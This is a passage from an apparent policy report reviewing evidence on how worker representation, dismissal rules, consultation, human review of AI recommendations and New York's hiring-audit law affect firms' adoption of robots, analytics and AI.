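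Partnership on AI's *Seeking Worker Input in the Use of AI* covers three unions, in the United States, Italy and Ireland, that have won AI-related job protections for only about 30,000 workers between them. The cases also don't show whether agreements lead firms to adopt more or less AI. Politico withdrew two tools and Telekom gets its approvals faster, but nobody knows what either company would have done without its agreement. The Oxford Internet Institute is studying how German works councils shape firms' use of AI, and its *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* describes the role of worker voice as "largely unstudied".

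## Statistical studies of worker representation, job protection and technology adoption

Economists have used data on thousands of workplaces to study whether giving workers a say makes firms adopt more technology or less. Contrary to what employers predict, most results suggest that firms whose workers have representatives adopt at least as much technology as similar firms without them, although one large German study found the opposite. The studies cover robots, data analytics and other digital equipment, but not generative AI.

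### Workplaces across Europe

Belloc and colleagues tested the theories of hold-up, substitution and voice using the 2019 European Company Survey. Managers at more than 20,000 workplaces with at least ten employees answered questions about their technology and staff. About a quarter of the workplaces had a union, a works council or another official body representing employees. About 7% used robots, and 45% used data analytics to improve production or services.

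Within the same country and industry, workplaces with worker representation were 7 percentage points more likely to use robots and 15 points more likely to use analytics. However, large workplaces are more likely to have both a works council and robots. Also adjusting for size, age, ownership, types of contract and market conditions shrank the gaps to 1.4 and 3.8 points. If 45 in 100 workplaces without representation used analytics, about 49 in 100 similar workplaces with representation would use them.

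Differences recorded in the survey explain at least three-quarters of each gap, so unrecorded differences could explain the rest. Good management, for example, may lead a firm both to get on with its union and to buy good software. The results are better evidence against a large negative effect than for a small positive one.

The survey also asked managers how much influence the representatives had. Workplaces where they had a moderate or great influence on training were 8 points more likely to use analytics than workplaces without representation. Where they had little or no influence on training, the gap was about 1 point, which could easily be chance. The pattern was the same for influence over working time and the organisation of work. The voice theory predicts this, but the cause could also run the other way, because a firm that brings in new software has to retrain people, which gives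 their representatives something to influence.

The positive link appeared only in countries and industries where employers and unions mostly negotiate wages above the level of the individual firm. This fits Freeman and Lazear's view of where councils work best. Britain and the United States mostly lack such bargaining, so the European average may overstate the benefits of new rights there.

### Italy's 15-employee threshold

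To get closer to cause and effect, Belloc and colleagues used a rule in Italy's Workers' Statute of 1970. Firms with more than 15 employees must accept a representative body if their workers ask for one. The body must be informed and consulted about matters such as dismissals and safety, and it can bargain over hours, workloads, training and the sharing of productivity gains. Firms just above and just below the threshold should otherwise be much alike, so the team compared them using a method called regression discontinuity.

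1. The team took about 13,000 firms that had answered a national survey in both 2015 and 2018. They used each firm's size in 2015 and its investments from 2015 to 2017, which makes it less likely that the investments determined the size.
2. They chose how far from the line to look. Starting with firms within one employee of it, they widened the band until the two sides began to differ in features such as age, exports or the education of staff. This gave a band of five employees either way, with 1,242 firms below the line and 1,170 above it.
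3. They checked that the rule made a difference. Firms above the line were 9.3 points more likely to have a representative body, which more than doubled the rate.
4. They compared the average investments of the two groups.

Firms above the line were 5.7 percentage points more likely to have invested in what the team calls advanced digital tools (the internet of things, big data analytics, virtual reality or cybersecurity). The difference for robots was too small to distinguish from chance. Firms above the line also trained a larger share of their staff and were more likely to have changed their production process. Employment growth, hiring and the mix of staff did not differ clearly, but firms above the line had a layoff rate 0.7 points lower.

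The robot result is inconclusive because only 1.3% of all firms in the survey had bought any robots. The true effect could be zero or large enough to double that share.

The result for digital tools depends on how the team compares firms. The table shows the difference between firms above and below the threshold, in percentage points, for three versions of the comparison. A dagger marks results that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

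| Outcome | Comparison of averages | Without firms of exactly 15 employees | Allowing for a trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a representative body | 9.3 | 12.0 | 4.6 |
| Invested in advanced digital tools | 5.7 | 4.0† | 1.0† |
| Invested in robots | 0.7† | −0.1† | 1.5† |
| Invested in ordinary computers and hardware | 2.8† | 3.9 | −1.8† |
| Share of staff trained | 3.5 | 2.7† | 4.5 |
| Changed its production process | 5.8 | 4.9 | 5.4 |

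The last column matters because larger firms buy more technology anyway. Suppose the share of firms investing in digital tools rose by one point with each extra employee, and the law had no effect. Firms with 15 to 20 employees have on average about 5.5 more employees than firms with 10 to 14, so comparing the averages would show a gap of about 5.5 points. Fitting a separate line through the firms on each side of the threshold accounts for the difference in size and reduces the gap to 1 point.

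The team prefers the comparison of averages because the band contains so few different firm sizes that a handful of unusual firms can tilt a fitted line. They also looked for gaps at made-up thresholds of 25 and 35 employees, where no rule changes, and found none. A steep trend with size should have produced gaps there. At a made-up threshold of 10, they found small positive gaps. So the trend probably explains some of the 5.7 points, but it's unclear how much.

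The middle column points to another problem. Leaving out firms with exactly 15 employees removes 335 firms from the group above the threshold and none from the group below it, so the main comparison seems to have counted these firms as covered, although the law applies only from 16 employees. Without them, the jump in representation is larger, as it should be if they were misclassified, but the effect on digital tools is smaller.

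It is also hard to believe that representation alone caused an effect this large. The rule gave a representative body to only about one extra firm in eleven, so a new body would have to raise a firm's chance of buying digital tools by about 60 percentage points to produce the whole 5.7-point gap. Roughly a third of firms below the threshold bought them anyway, so almost every firm that gained a body would have had to buy them. When the team does this calculation formally, leaving out firms with 15 staff, it gets 32 points, which is still a lot for a small body in a firm with fewer than 20 staff.

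Other rules that change at the same threshold may explain part of the gap. Firms with more than 15 employees face stricter rules on unfair dismissal and can use a public scheme that tops up wages while a firm restructures. Reforms in 2012 and 2014 narrowed the difference in dismissal protection, though the 2014 reform applied only to new hires. The results barely changed when the team dropped firms that had used the wage scheme or changed their recruitment because of the reform, but the team accepts that it may still be measuring the joint effect of representation and job protection. Employers just above the threshold may also treat staff better so that nobody asks for a representative body.

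The Italian data provide fairly good evidence that crossing the threshold, with all the rights that come with it, did not reduce investment by much, if at all. The change in production processes is the only technology-related result that is statistically significant in all three versions, so representation may affect how firms organise work more reliably than it affects what they buy.

### German works councils and digital equipment

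German works councils have stronger rights over technology than Italian worker representatives, but the largest statistical study of them has less favourable results. *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2018) used a 2016 survey that asked managers to rate, from 1 to 10, how well equipped their establishment was with digital technologies compared with others in its sector.

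In the raw answers, establishments with works councils looked better equipped, again largely because they were bigger. Among otherwise similar establishments, those with a council rated themselves 5.8 on average and those without one 6.1. The gap was still 0.3 points after the team reweighted the establishments without councils to match the recorded characteristics of those with them. There was no clear difference in how intensively the two groups had considered digital technology. Councils could be delaying or reshaping projects after managers have thought of them, but the survey can't show this.

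The gap disappeared in establishments with more than 500 employees, where councils have the most staff time and the widest powers. The sample included only 173 such establishments, but if councils' legal powers held technology back, the effect should be strongest there. Larger councils may also have the specialists to deal with proposals quickly, as Deutsche Telekom's does.

Genz and colleagues expected councils to welcome technology that spares workers heavy lifting, noise or awkward postures, and their results partly support this. The more employees did physically demanding work, the smaller the gap between establishments with and without a council. But they estimate that the gap closes only when about 85% of the workforce does such work. Even where all employees did, establishments with councils were ahead by just 0.1 points, and only 46 establishments in the sample had such a workforce.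 After reweighting, the pattern for equipment could not be distinguished from chance, but it held for how seriously managers had considered digital technology. The exception would not apply at the electricity company, where the work involves no heavy lifting.

Several differences between the studies could explain why the German result is negative and the European and Italian ones are not:

- **Rights.** An Italian body has nothing like a German council's power over monitoring software, so an employer has less reason to expect delay.
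- **Questions.** The European and Italian surveys asked whether a firm used or had bought a technology, whereas the German one asked managers to compare themselves with their sector. A manager with a works council may have more demanding competitors in mind. A firm could also buy more kinds of tool and still equip fewer of its people with them.
- **Adjustments.** Genz and colleagues compared establishments with a similar general state of technology and similar profits. If councils affect either of these, the adjustment removes part of their influence. Belloc and colleagues kept their list of adjustments short for this reason.
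- **Sample.** The German results on equipment cover only establishments whose managers saw some potential in digital technology. If talking to a council makes managers more likely to see potential, the group with councils will include more beginners.

The gap of 0.3 on a ten-point scale is small, and Genz and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from it. The basic pattern held when they looked only at establishments and councils that dated from before 1996, long before current digital plans could have prompted workers to elect a council.

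### Monitoring software

Most unions care more about tools that monitor workers than about digital tools in general. *Contested Transparency* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2023) uses a question in the European survey on whether a workplace used data analytics to monitor employees' performance. About 27% of workplaces did. Those with employee representation were 3.6 percentage points more likely to do so than similar workplaces without it, and about 3 points more likely to have expanded their monitoring in the previous three years. The link was similar within the countries whose laws give representatives special rights over such software.

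The team's explanation is that representation can reduce workers' resistance to monitoring, though it also has drawbacks for employers. Negotiating takes time, and limits on the use of the data make it less useful for disciplining people. But workers who trust those limits are less likely to resent the software, hide what they do or put in less effort. If that benefit outweighs the drawbacks, an employer with a works council has more reason to monitor than one without. The phone worker might accept call scores that her supervisor can't see, as at Deutsche Telekom, but resist the same scores if they were used to set her shifts.

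The team also compared workplaces just above and below the size thresholds for representation in several countries. Among workplaces within four employees of a threshold, those above it were 4.6 percentage points more likely to have a representative body and 4.6 points more likely to use digital monitoring. For representation alone to explain the difference in monitoring, every workplace that gained a body because of the threshold would have had to start monitoring as a result, which is even less plausible than the Italian figure. The difference in monitoring was not statistically significant in a narrower band or among firms with only one site. The survey measured size, representation and monitoring at the same time, so it can't show which came first.

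The data make it hard to argue that representation keeps monitoring software out. They don't show whether representation makes the software less harmful, because the managers did not say how they used the monitoring results and nobody asked their staff about stress. The closest evidence on that question is a finding about innovation, which Belloc and colleagues describe as exploratory. In workplaces where many people had to solve unfamiliar problems, monitoring was associated with fewer small improvements to the production process, and this association was weaker where workers had representation.

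### Narrower jobs

Most surveys ignore fragmentation, but *Coevolution of Job Automation Risk and Workplace Governance* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2022) has some bearing on it. The study used the 2010 and 2015 rounds of the European Working Conditions Survey, each with nearly 44,000 workers, to calculate how easy each person's job would be to automate, based on the tasks they did rather than their job title. Workers with representation had jobs that were harder to automate, with more complex and varied tasks, and the link was stronger for people with less education.

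Their theory is that worker representation and complex work reinforce each other. An employer without worker representatives may split work into simple tasks because these are easy to supervise and the workers are easy to replace. Those workers then have little attachment to the job and little reason to organise. An employer who has to deal with representatives gains more by offering interesting work in return for commitment, which gives workers more to defend. Both arrangements can last, even if the second would be better for everyone. The data fit the theory but don't test it, and the team claims only a correlation. Another possible explanation is that people with complex jobs are better at getting representation.

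If the theory is right, the electricity company could make the phone worker replaceable years before it buys a chatbot, by giving her a script and sending anything complicated to someone else. A law that applied only when the chatbot arrived would come too late to prevent this.

### What happens to workers when robots arrive

Unlike most of the surveys above, studies of robots in Germany follow what happened to workers after adoption. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) compared local areas whose industries were more or less exposed to robots. Robots displaced manufacturing jobs, but new service jobs fully made up for the loss. An early version, *German Robots* (2017), put the loss at two manufacturing jobs per robot, or roughly 275,000 jobs between 1994 and 2014. People already working in the affected plants became more likely to keep their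 jobs, often by taking over new tasks, and most of the burden fell on young people entering the labour market.

*Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025), which shares two authors with the earlier study, found that the job losses were concentrated in areas where few workers belonged to unions. Areas with strong unions may differ from others in many ways, so the paper also compared individual plants. It followed 17,721 production workers in 718 plants around the time when some of the plants first installed robots, between 2015 and 2018. It paired each worker in a plant that installed robots with a similar worker in a plant that never had any. The two plants were in the same industry, and either both had a works council or neither did. The paper then compared how robots changed workers' prospects in plants with a council and in plants without one.

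In plants with a works council, workers became about 4 percentage points more likely to stay with their employer after robots arrived. In plants without one, robots brought no such gain, and after three years the affected workers were about 1 percentage point less likely to have a job anywhere. Workers aged 55 and over benefited most from a council because they had the most trouble finding new work after leaving, and having one raised their chance of being employed by about 2 percentage points. Councils also have a say in workers' pay grades. Among workers who stayed, those in routine manual jobs earned about 3.5% more in plants with a council, because those in plants without one took pay cuts.

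The effect of a council on job security was strongest in the quarter of plants where replacement workers were easiest to find. Where labour was scarce, employers kept their workers with or without a council. Legal protection would therefore matter most to workers who are easy to replace, like the phone worker.

Findeisen and colleagues found that plants with councils were no less likely to adopt robots, and that new adopters with councils had about as many robots per worker as those without. However, the share of robots that worked behind a safety fence was 17 percentage points higher in plants with councils, and these robots tend to be larger and more productive. During installation, the gap between the two groups in the share of staff receiving training widened from about 5 percentage points to nearly 15, then narrowed. Output per worker in adopters with councils was roughly 12% higher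 than in comparable adopters without them before installation, and about 30% higher afterwards.

The team thinks that a council makes displacing workers expensive, so managers buy only robots that raise output enough to cover the expense. If so, a council prevents automation that would eliminate jobs for little gain. But this part of the study covers fewer than 200 plants with robots, the estimates are imprecise, and the plants with councils may have been better run from the start. The team calls these patterns descriptive. Its evidence on job security is stronger, although it still depends on the assumption that nothing else changed differently in plants with councils when the robots arrived.

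### Who pays for the protection

Findeisen and colleagues report that plants with councils hired fewer new people around the time they adopted robots than plants without councils did, but total employment changed by about the same amount in both. The councils therefore affected who held the jobs but had little effect on how many there were. The people who were not hired as a result were probably younger and had no vote in the council election.

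American results are worse for unions. Huetsch compared local labour markets in the United States since 1980 and found that overall employment declined faster where more of the workers exposed to automation belonged to unions. Young workers lost more jobs and pay than older ones. This is because when layoffs are expensive, firms shrink by not replacing people who leave, and they start before the technology arrives, knowing they will need fewer staff. Haapanala, Marx and Parolin compared 27 European countries and the United States and also found that strong unions contribute to a divide between insiders and outsiders in industrial work.

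German councils and American unions may affect total employment differently because the two countries set pay differently. An American union usually bargains over wages with the individual firm, which gives the firm a reason to automate or shrink, whereas a German council mostly can't bargain over wages. This would match the European finding that representation goes with more technology only where wage bargaining happens above the firm, but none of these studies tests the explanation directly.

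### Seats on the board

Workers can also have a say through seats on a company's board. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining studied a German reform that stopped requiring smaller stock corporations founded after August 1994 to give workers a third of the seats, but kept the requirement for those founded earlier. Companies founded shortly before and after that date should be much alike, so comparing them should give a good estimate of the effect of worker seats. According to Belloc and colleagues' summary of the study, worker seats raised investment in physical capital and had no effect on wages. Jäger and colleagues also found that companies with worker seats outsourced less.

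The result contradicts the simplest version of hold-up, in which any power for workers deters investment. But workers with a third of board seats can argue and see the accounts without being able to block anything, so this is closer to a test of board-level consultation than of codetermination over a particular piece of software. Britain's TUC is asking for a similar share of seats.

### Stricter dismissal rules

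Economists disagree about whether rules that make dismissal harder speed up automation. Evidence from whole industries and countries suggests that strong labour institutions speed it up. Presidente found that industries with more strikes later bought more robots. *Robots and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2020) cites Acemoglu and Restrepo, who found that countries with higher union membership also had more robots.

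Industry and country averages can mislead, though. Germany has strong unions and many robots, but it also has a large car industry, and car makers everywhere buy robots. The survey of individual European workplaces gives the theory little support. Belloc and colleagues found that a history of strikes did not explain why workplaces with representation used more technology. The link between representation and technology was also stronger in countries with relatively weak dismissal rules, the opposite of what we would expect if firms automated to get around rigid ones.

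The results on robots are less clear. Where representatives had a strong influence over layoffs, workplaces were 2.8 percentage points more likely to use robots than those without representation. The gap was 1.7 points where representatives had little influence, and there was no gap where nobody had considered layoffs. The substitution theory predicts this ordering, but the difference between 2.8 and 1.7 could easily be due to chance.

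These studies test whether representation works by making dismissal harder, so they give only indirect evidence of what a stricter dismissal law would do. The Italian threshold gives more direct evidence because dismissal protection also changes there. Firms above the threshold had fewer layoffs and no clear loss of jobs or investment. But the reforms had already weakened the protection, and representation changed at the same threshold, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dismissal law. None of these studies covers a duty that applies only when AI displaces someone, such as the severance pay in New Jersey's FAIR Act.

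### From robots to generative AI

The technology in these studies is very different from a chatbot that answers the phone. Belloc and colleagues described the analytics in the 2019 survey as "software-based artificial intelligence tools", but a manager with an ordinary sales dashboard could truthfully have said yes to the survey's question about analytics. In the Italian survey, a firm that had bought only cybersecurity software counted as an adopter of advanced digital tools.

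The finding that worker power does not deter investment probably holds for AI too. Hold-up should be a greater risk for robots than for rented software, so if works councils did not deter German plants from buying robots, the risk of hold-up is unlikely to deter the electricity company from renting AI software.

Delay is a bigger worry because AI models change often. In the German survey of 2016, establishments with councils already had slightly less digital equipment. A general agreement like Deutsche Telekom's may avoid delay, but none of these studies distinguishes councils with such an agreement from councils that negotiate each tool.

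Workers may also gain less from representation with generative AI than they did with robots. Councils helped production workers partly by getting them retrained for other tasks in the same plant, and a welding robot leaves many such tasks. Generative AI can take over many kinds of office task, including some that a displaced phone worker might have moved into. A council could still slow dismissals, but it would have fewer tasks to retrain workers for.

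The harm to newcomers is more likely to carry over to AI, because firms can respond to any technology by not hiring, which is easiest where turnover is high. A call centre that loses a quarter of its staff each year could halve its workforce in under three years without dismissing anyone, and a council whose main power is to prevent dismissals would have little to object to.

Managers' answers also miss some AI use. Employees need management's approval to install a welding robot, but they can open a chatbot in a browser without it, and many do. Surveys that ask only what the firm has bought will therefore understate AI use, perhaps most where official approval takes longest. If works councils delay official tools and staff use their own instead, the data would show less adoption even though just as many people were using AI.

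## Experiments on consultation, regulation and human review

Firms with worker representation may differ from other firms in ways that the statistical studies did not record. Experiments can avoid this problem because the researchers decide who faces a rule. But most of the experiments below used simulated software or hypothetical plans, with no real jobs or purchases at stake, which makes them less realistic. Unlike the studies of robots, though, the experiments are about AI or algorithmic management.

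### Consulting workers about a simulated system

Employers worry that consultation will reduce output, because it takes time and workers may insist on a weaker system. In the OECD paper *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez (2025) looked for designs that would avoid this loss. In an experiment with workers at three German manufacturing firms, Milanez altered a simulated algorithmic management system in ways that affected both the firm's productivity and the workers' job quality. In consultations, workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design that they judged would keep the productivity gains and improve job quality.

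An example from the electricity company shows how a system might become gentler without losing output. If an average call lasts five minutes and the software connects the next one after two seconds, lengthening the gap to twelve seconds would cut the number of calls each worker takes by about 3%. The company would lose nothing if one call in thirty came from a customer ringing back because of a mistake, and the longer gap prevented those mistakes. Managers may not know about the repeat calls, and workers may not know how little the pause reduces output. A simulation lets both sides try the longer gap before anyone commits to it, which could help with the mistrust that Freeman and Lazear describe.

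The experiment makes it harder to argue that a better deal for workers must always reduce output. It is much weaker evidence of how often both sides can gain, because it covered only three firms. Milanez calls for further studies with more participants, in other sectors and countries. Firms that let researchers study consultation probably already get on with their works councils. The productivity finding is also a judgement by the people who negotiated the design, who had some reason to think well of it.

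The experiment was set in Germany, where managers need the works council's agreement to use monitoring software and so have a reason to take its suggestions seriously. Employers with only a duty to consult have less reason to do so. The experiment is therefore better evidence for codetermination, or for consultation backed by it, than for a duty to consult alone.

The participants were also deciding how a system should work, which is easier to agree on than whether to have one. A longer gap between calls can suit everyone, but a chatbot that takes half the calls is unlikely to suit the people it replaces, however it is designed. An agreement on a simulated system also did not oblige a firm to keep the same settings a year later, when it might be short of money.

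*Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance* (Brahm, Lafortune and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger field experiment, in 12,761 small and medium-sized firms, that encouraged managers and workers to collaborate on safety. It led to more training and fewer accidents, and the firms did not take on extra workers. These were real outcomes, not judgements about a simulation. But the experiment did not cover software, and firms were free to ignore the encouragement. Accidents also cost employers money as well as hurting workers, whereas call scores and job cuts divide the two sides more sharply.

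In *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, an OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries, almost two-thirds said their firms already consulted workers or their representatives about algorithmic management. The OECD adds that researchers still need to measure how well such steps work. Among European and Japanese firms without algorithmic management tools, staff resistance was the second most common reason for not adopting them, after cost. Consultation could speed up adoption by reducing this resistance, but it might also give reluctant staff a better chance to stop a tool.

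### Managers who read about AI rules

Testing whether regulation slows adoption is difficult, because a law usually applies to every firm in a place at once. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, got round this by varying what managers read. They surveyed more than a thousand American managers in healthcare, transport and retail. All the managers read a short introduction to the spread of AI, and chance decided which of them also read about one of these:

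- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a federal bill that would make large firms assess their own AI systems;
- the approach of the regulator for their industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration for healthcare;
- laws that already applied to AI, including negligence, labour and civil rights law;
- California's consumer privacy act, which was about to take effect.

The managers then said how many of their business processes would use AI in the following year. The average was about 3.4, according to Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the team's own summary of its results. Reading about the Algorithmic Accountability Act reduced the number by about 16%, or roughly half a process per firm, and the other three texts also reduced it.

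Managers also divided up an imaginary AI budget. On average they gave 15% to developing a strategy, 16% to training current staff and 15% to buying AI from suppliers, with the rest going to research, hiring and computing. Managers who read about regulation other than the privacy act put two or three percentage points more of the budget into strategy, mostly taken from training and purchases. This small shift could hurt workers, since unions want employers to provide retraining. The managers also planned to hire more managers. The 2019 paper reported that this came at the expense of other workers, while the later summary found no effect on hiring in other occupations.

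This evidence supports the employers' argument less than it first appears to, because one of the two strongest effects on adoption came from the text about existing law (Larsen and Lee 2022, *AI Ethics, Regulation & Firm Implications*). The managers who read it already had to obey those laws, so at least part of the fall in planned adoption came from thinking about legal risk, not from any new burden. Some of them may have dropped a plan that would have got their firm sued, and others may have dropped a harmless one because the text reminded them of lawsuits.

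Planned adoption fell more at firms with revenue under $10 million, yet most of them would have been exempt from the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which applied only to firms with at least $50 million in annual receipts or personal information on more than a million consumers. If their managers were reacting to the general idea of regulation, employers are right that a law can deter firms it doesn't cover. Legislators could reduce this effect with little effort by making exemptions clear and telling small firms about them.

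The texts had no significant effect on planned adoption in transport. Larsen and Lee attribute this to the road safety regulator's promise to remove unnecessary barriers to self-driving vehicles. Managers may therefore respond to how welcoming a regulator sounds as well as to what it requires.

The most awkward result for unions is that none of the four texts led managers to attach more importance to layoffs and other labour issues, even though one mentioned labour law. All four did make managers attach more importance to safety. General AI rules could therefore slow adoption a little without making managers think more about their staff. But none of the texts described the kind of law unions are asking for, such as one requiring human review of dismissals, and a rule about workers might have made managers pay more attention to them.

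The results are also old. *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) appeared in print five years after the working paper, but it reports the same kind of experiment on stated intentions. In 2019 no chatbot could have taken over most of a phone worker's calls, and a manager who put off buying AI gave up fairly little. Delay is a bigger disadvantage now that competitors use much better tools, so the same text might have less effect today. However, today's laws can carry fines, which could influence managers more than a paragraph in a survey.

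The managers also risked nothing by lowering a number on a questionnaire. They answered soon after reading about the rules, when legal risk was on their minds, and nobody checked what their firms bought the next year. A real law would also bind a firm's rivals, which an experiment on individual managers can't reproduce. The Italian and European studies of worker representation measured what firms had done and found no sign that investment fell by anything close to 16%. They concern a different kind of rule, so they don't refute the 16% figure, but they are a reason not to use it as a forecast.

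### People who check the AI's advice

Human review is the union demand with the most legal backing, but it is only useful if reviewers notice when the software is wrong. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, tested this with a hiring task. The 528 participants were Americans recruited online, and most had little or no hiring experience.

1. Each participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. The jobs were either well paid, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer, or badly paid, such as housekeeper and usher.
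2. Four of the five candidates were equally well qualified. Two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, which the CVs signalled through names and membership of student and community groups. The fifth was plainly unsuitable and served as a check on whether the participant was paying attention.
3. Anyone who avoided the fifth candidate had to pick either two White candidates and one other, or the reverse. Each choice therefore leaned one way.
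4. Participants did the task once without advice and then three times with recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had in fact fixed the recommendations to be balanced, moderately biased or completely biased. They took the moderate level from the way three real language models ranked such CVs.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which the advice favoured White candidates, and the estimated percentage in which people's choices did.

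| Advice | Well-paid jobs: AI | Well-paid jobs: people | Badly paid jobs: AI | Badly paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49 | – | 41 |
| Balanced | 50 | 49 | 50 | 54 |
| Moderately for White candidates | 74 | 75 | 77 | 70 |
| Moderately against White candidates | 26 | 25 | 24 | 23 |
| Always for White candidates | 100 | 90 | 100 | 85 |
| Always against White candidates | 0 | 9 | 0 | 14 |

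People showed no clear preference when they had no advice or balanced advice. With moderately biased advice, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. They resisted a little only when the bias was total, and still went along with it in about 85 to 90% of cases. Some of the differences between the choices people made with moderately biased advice and with balanced or no advice could be due to chance, but the general pattern is very unlikely to be.

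Scepticism about the AI protected people from only some of its biases. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant shifted their choices by only about 4 percentage points when the AI followed a familiar stereotype, favouring White candidates for well-paid jobs and others for badly paid ones. When the AI was just as biased in the opposite direction, the same group shifted by about 49 points. They seem to have recognised the bias they had heard of and missed the other one. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 260 people, on German and Turkish candidates, in which people relied on the AI less once they noticed its bias. This would be little help to a phone worker whose software marks her down for long pauses, because few supervisors would recognise that as a bias.

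Of the conditions tested, an implicit association test came closest to helping. This sorting task, which many employers use in training, measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Participants who took it before the hiring task made choices that were about 13% less stereotyped, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the effect is uncertain. The test seems to have made choices less stereotyped in general, with no clear sign that it made people less likely to follow the AI. Hiring experience, knowledge of AI and test scores made no significant difference.

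These results may make human reviewers look worse than they are, because the four serious candidates were equally good and participants lost nothing by following the AI. Someone with four minutes and no reason to prefer one CV over another might sensibly use the recommendation to break the tie. The AI never recommended the unsuitable candidate, so the experiment can't show whether people would have followed an obviously bad recommendation. Participants chose that candidate on their own in about one trial in seven, and the researchers dropped those trials from the analysis.

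Breaking ties in this way still adds up to discrimination. Suppose a firm fills 1,000 interview places from equally good candidates, using many reviewers. Each choice is defensible, but White candidates get far more than their share, and no reviewer sees enough cases to notice the pattern. An audit of all the decisions together could easily find this kind of error, which is hard for a person checking one decision at a time to detect.

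The participants were also doing a short paid task online, whereas a professional recruiter has more at stake and perhaps more CVs to get through and less patience. Earlier findings are mixed on whether people reduce or increase an AI system's bias, and some studies found that people rely on AI less when the task is easy. Explanations of the AI's advice helped in some experiments and not in others. People probably correct software best when its mistake is easy to see. Supervisors at Taobao, for instance, coped better with technical failures than with angry customers.

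### What this means for a rule on dismissals

California's SB 947 requires a person to corroborate a dismissal that rests mainly on a score. The experiment suggests that giving this person independent evidence is not enough if they see the software's answer first. The participants had CVs with everything they needed to reach their own view, but most of their choices still matched the advice.

The final text of SB 947 doesn't require even that, because a supervisor can confirm a low score with the data behind it. Suppose the phone worker's supervisor goes further and listens to the five calls the software marked lowest, out of the 1,500 the worker took that quarter. Almost anyone's five worst calls would sound bad, so the supervisor would sincerely conclude that the software was right, without having learned whether the worker is worse than her colleagues.

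A more useful check would be for the supervisor to rate a random sample of calls from the worker and a few colleagues before seeing any scores. If those ratings put the worker near the middle, the score has a problem. Wilson and colleagues did not test having reviewers commit to a judgment before seeing the advice, so the benefit of rating first is a plausible guess. The check would also take several hours for each dismissal, which is little for a decision about someone's livelihood but a lot for a company that wants to dismiss the bottom 5% every three months.

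Human review may work better or worse for dismissal than for hiring. A supervisor usually knows the worker, perhaps for years, and has information the software lacks, such as that she gets the calls from people whose electricity the company has just cut off. But a supervisor who never liked her may be glad of a score that justifies dismissing her. One who disagrees with the score may also hesitate to say so, because overruling the software means taking the blame if she does badly next quarter, and agreeing with it carries no such risk. Participants in the Washington experiment had no grudge against a worker and no risk of blame for overruling the software.

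New Jersey's FAIR Act would require trained reviewers with the authority to override the software. The participants had full authority, since only their choice counted, but they seldom overrode the AI. Authority may still be necessary in a real company, where a reviewer without it can't change the decision. The results on the implicit association test are too weak to show that a short training course would help, and the law would need to require more than attendance.

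The number of times reviewers overrule the software is also a poor measure of a law's success. If the software picks 100 workers for dismissal and is wrong about 20 of them, reviewers who reject one recommendation in ten without much thought would save about two of the 20, along with eight workers whom the software had judged correctly. Careful reviewers who caught three-quarters of the mistakes would save 15 of the 20. A regulator that looked only at reversals would count ten in the first case and at least 15 in the second, and might not think the difference large. It would learn more by adding a few invented cases with obviously wrong scores to the reviewers' work and counting how many they caught.

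Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that current rules calling for a human in the loop fall short because people can't adequately spot the bias that reaches them. The researchers don't conclude, however, that people should leave these decisions to machines. Aylin Caliskan, one of the four, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that responsibility should not fall only on the people who use AI, and that the scientists who build the systems must also reduce the systems' biases. These views fit better with the union demand for an independent assessment before use than with human review alone.

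The evidence also favours laws that regulate outcomes, such as Illinois's ban on discriminatory effects, over laws that prescribe a procedure, because a supervisor's signature on each decision doesn't change its effect. But when a worker's score is wrong, the best available protection is still to have a person listen to the calls before a decision is made.

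## Compliance with laws on hiring algorithms and AI layoffs

Audit and disclosure rules work only if employers comply, and two in New York are old enough to check. Since July 2023 New York City has enforced a law on bias audits of hiring software, and since March 2025 the state's layoff notices have asked employers whether automation was a cause. Few employers have posted an audit, and none appears to have answered yes on a layoff notice, but it is hard to tell how many are breaking the rules.

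### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its law covers tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation for hiring or promotion. It doesn't cover dismissal, shifts or pay, so the phone worker's call scores would matter only if the electricity company used them to decide whom to promote. The statute and its final rule, both in City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), forbid an employer to use such a tool unless:

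- an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year;
- the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website;
- the employer has told candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use the tool and what qualities the tool assesses.

Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

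The audit's main calculation is the impact ratio, which is the share of each group that the tool selects divided by the share for the most-selected group. These rows come from an invented example in the city's rule, with 2,571 applicants.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.98 |
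| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

For Black men, the unrounded rates are 42.04% and 52.18%, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.806, or 0.81 in the table. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

American discrimination law has a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. In the city's example, only Native American women fall below 0.8, and the city's rule lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Leaving out small groups has a statistical justification, since selecting one more of the 17 women would raise their ratio to 0.90. But the published results can then omit the smallest minorities.

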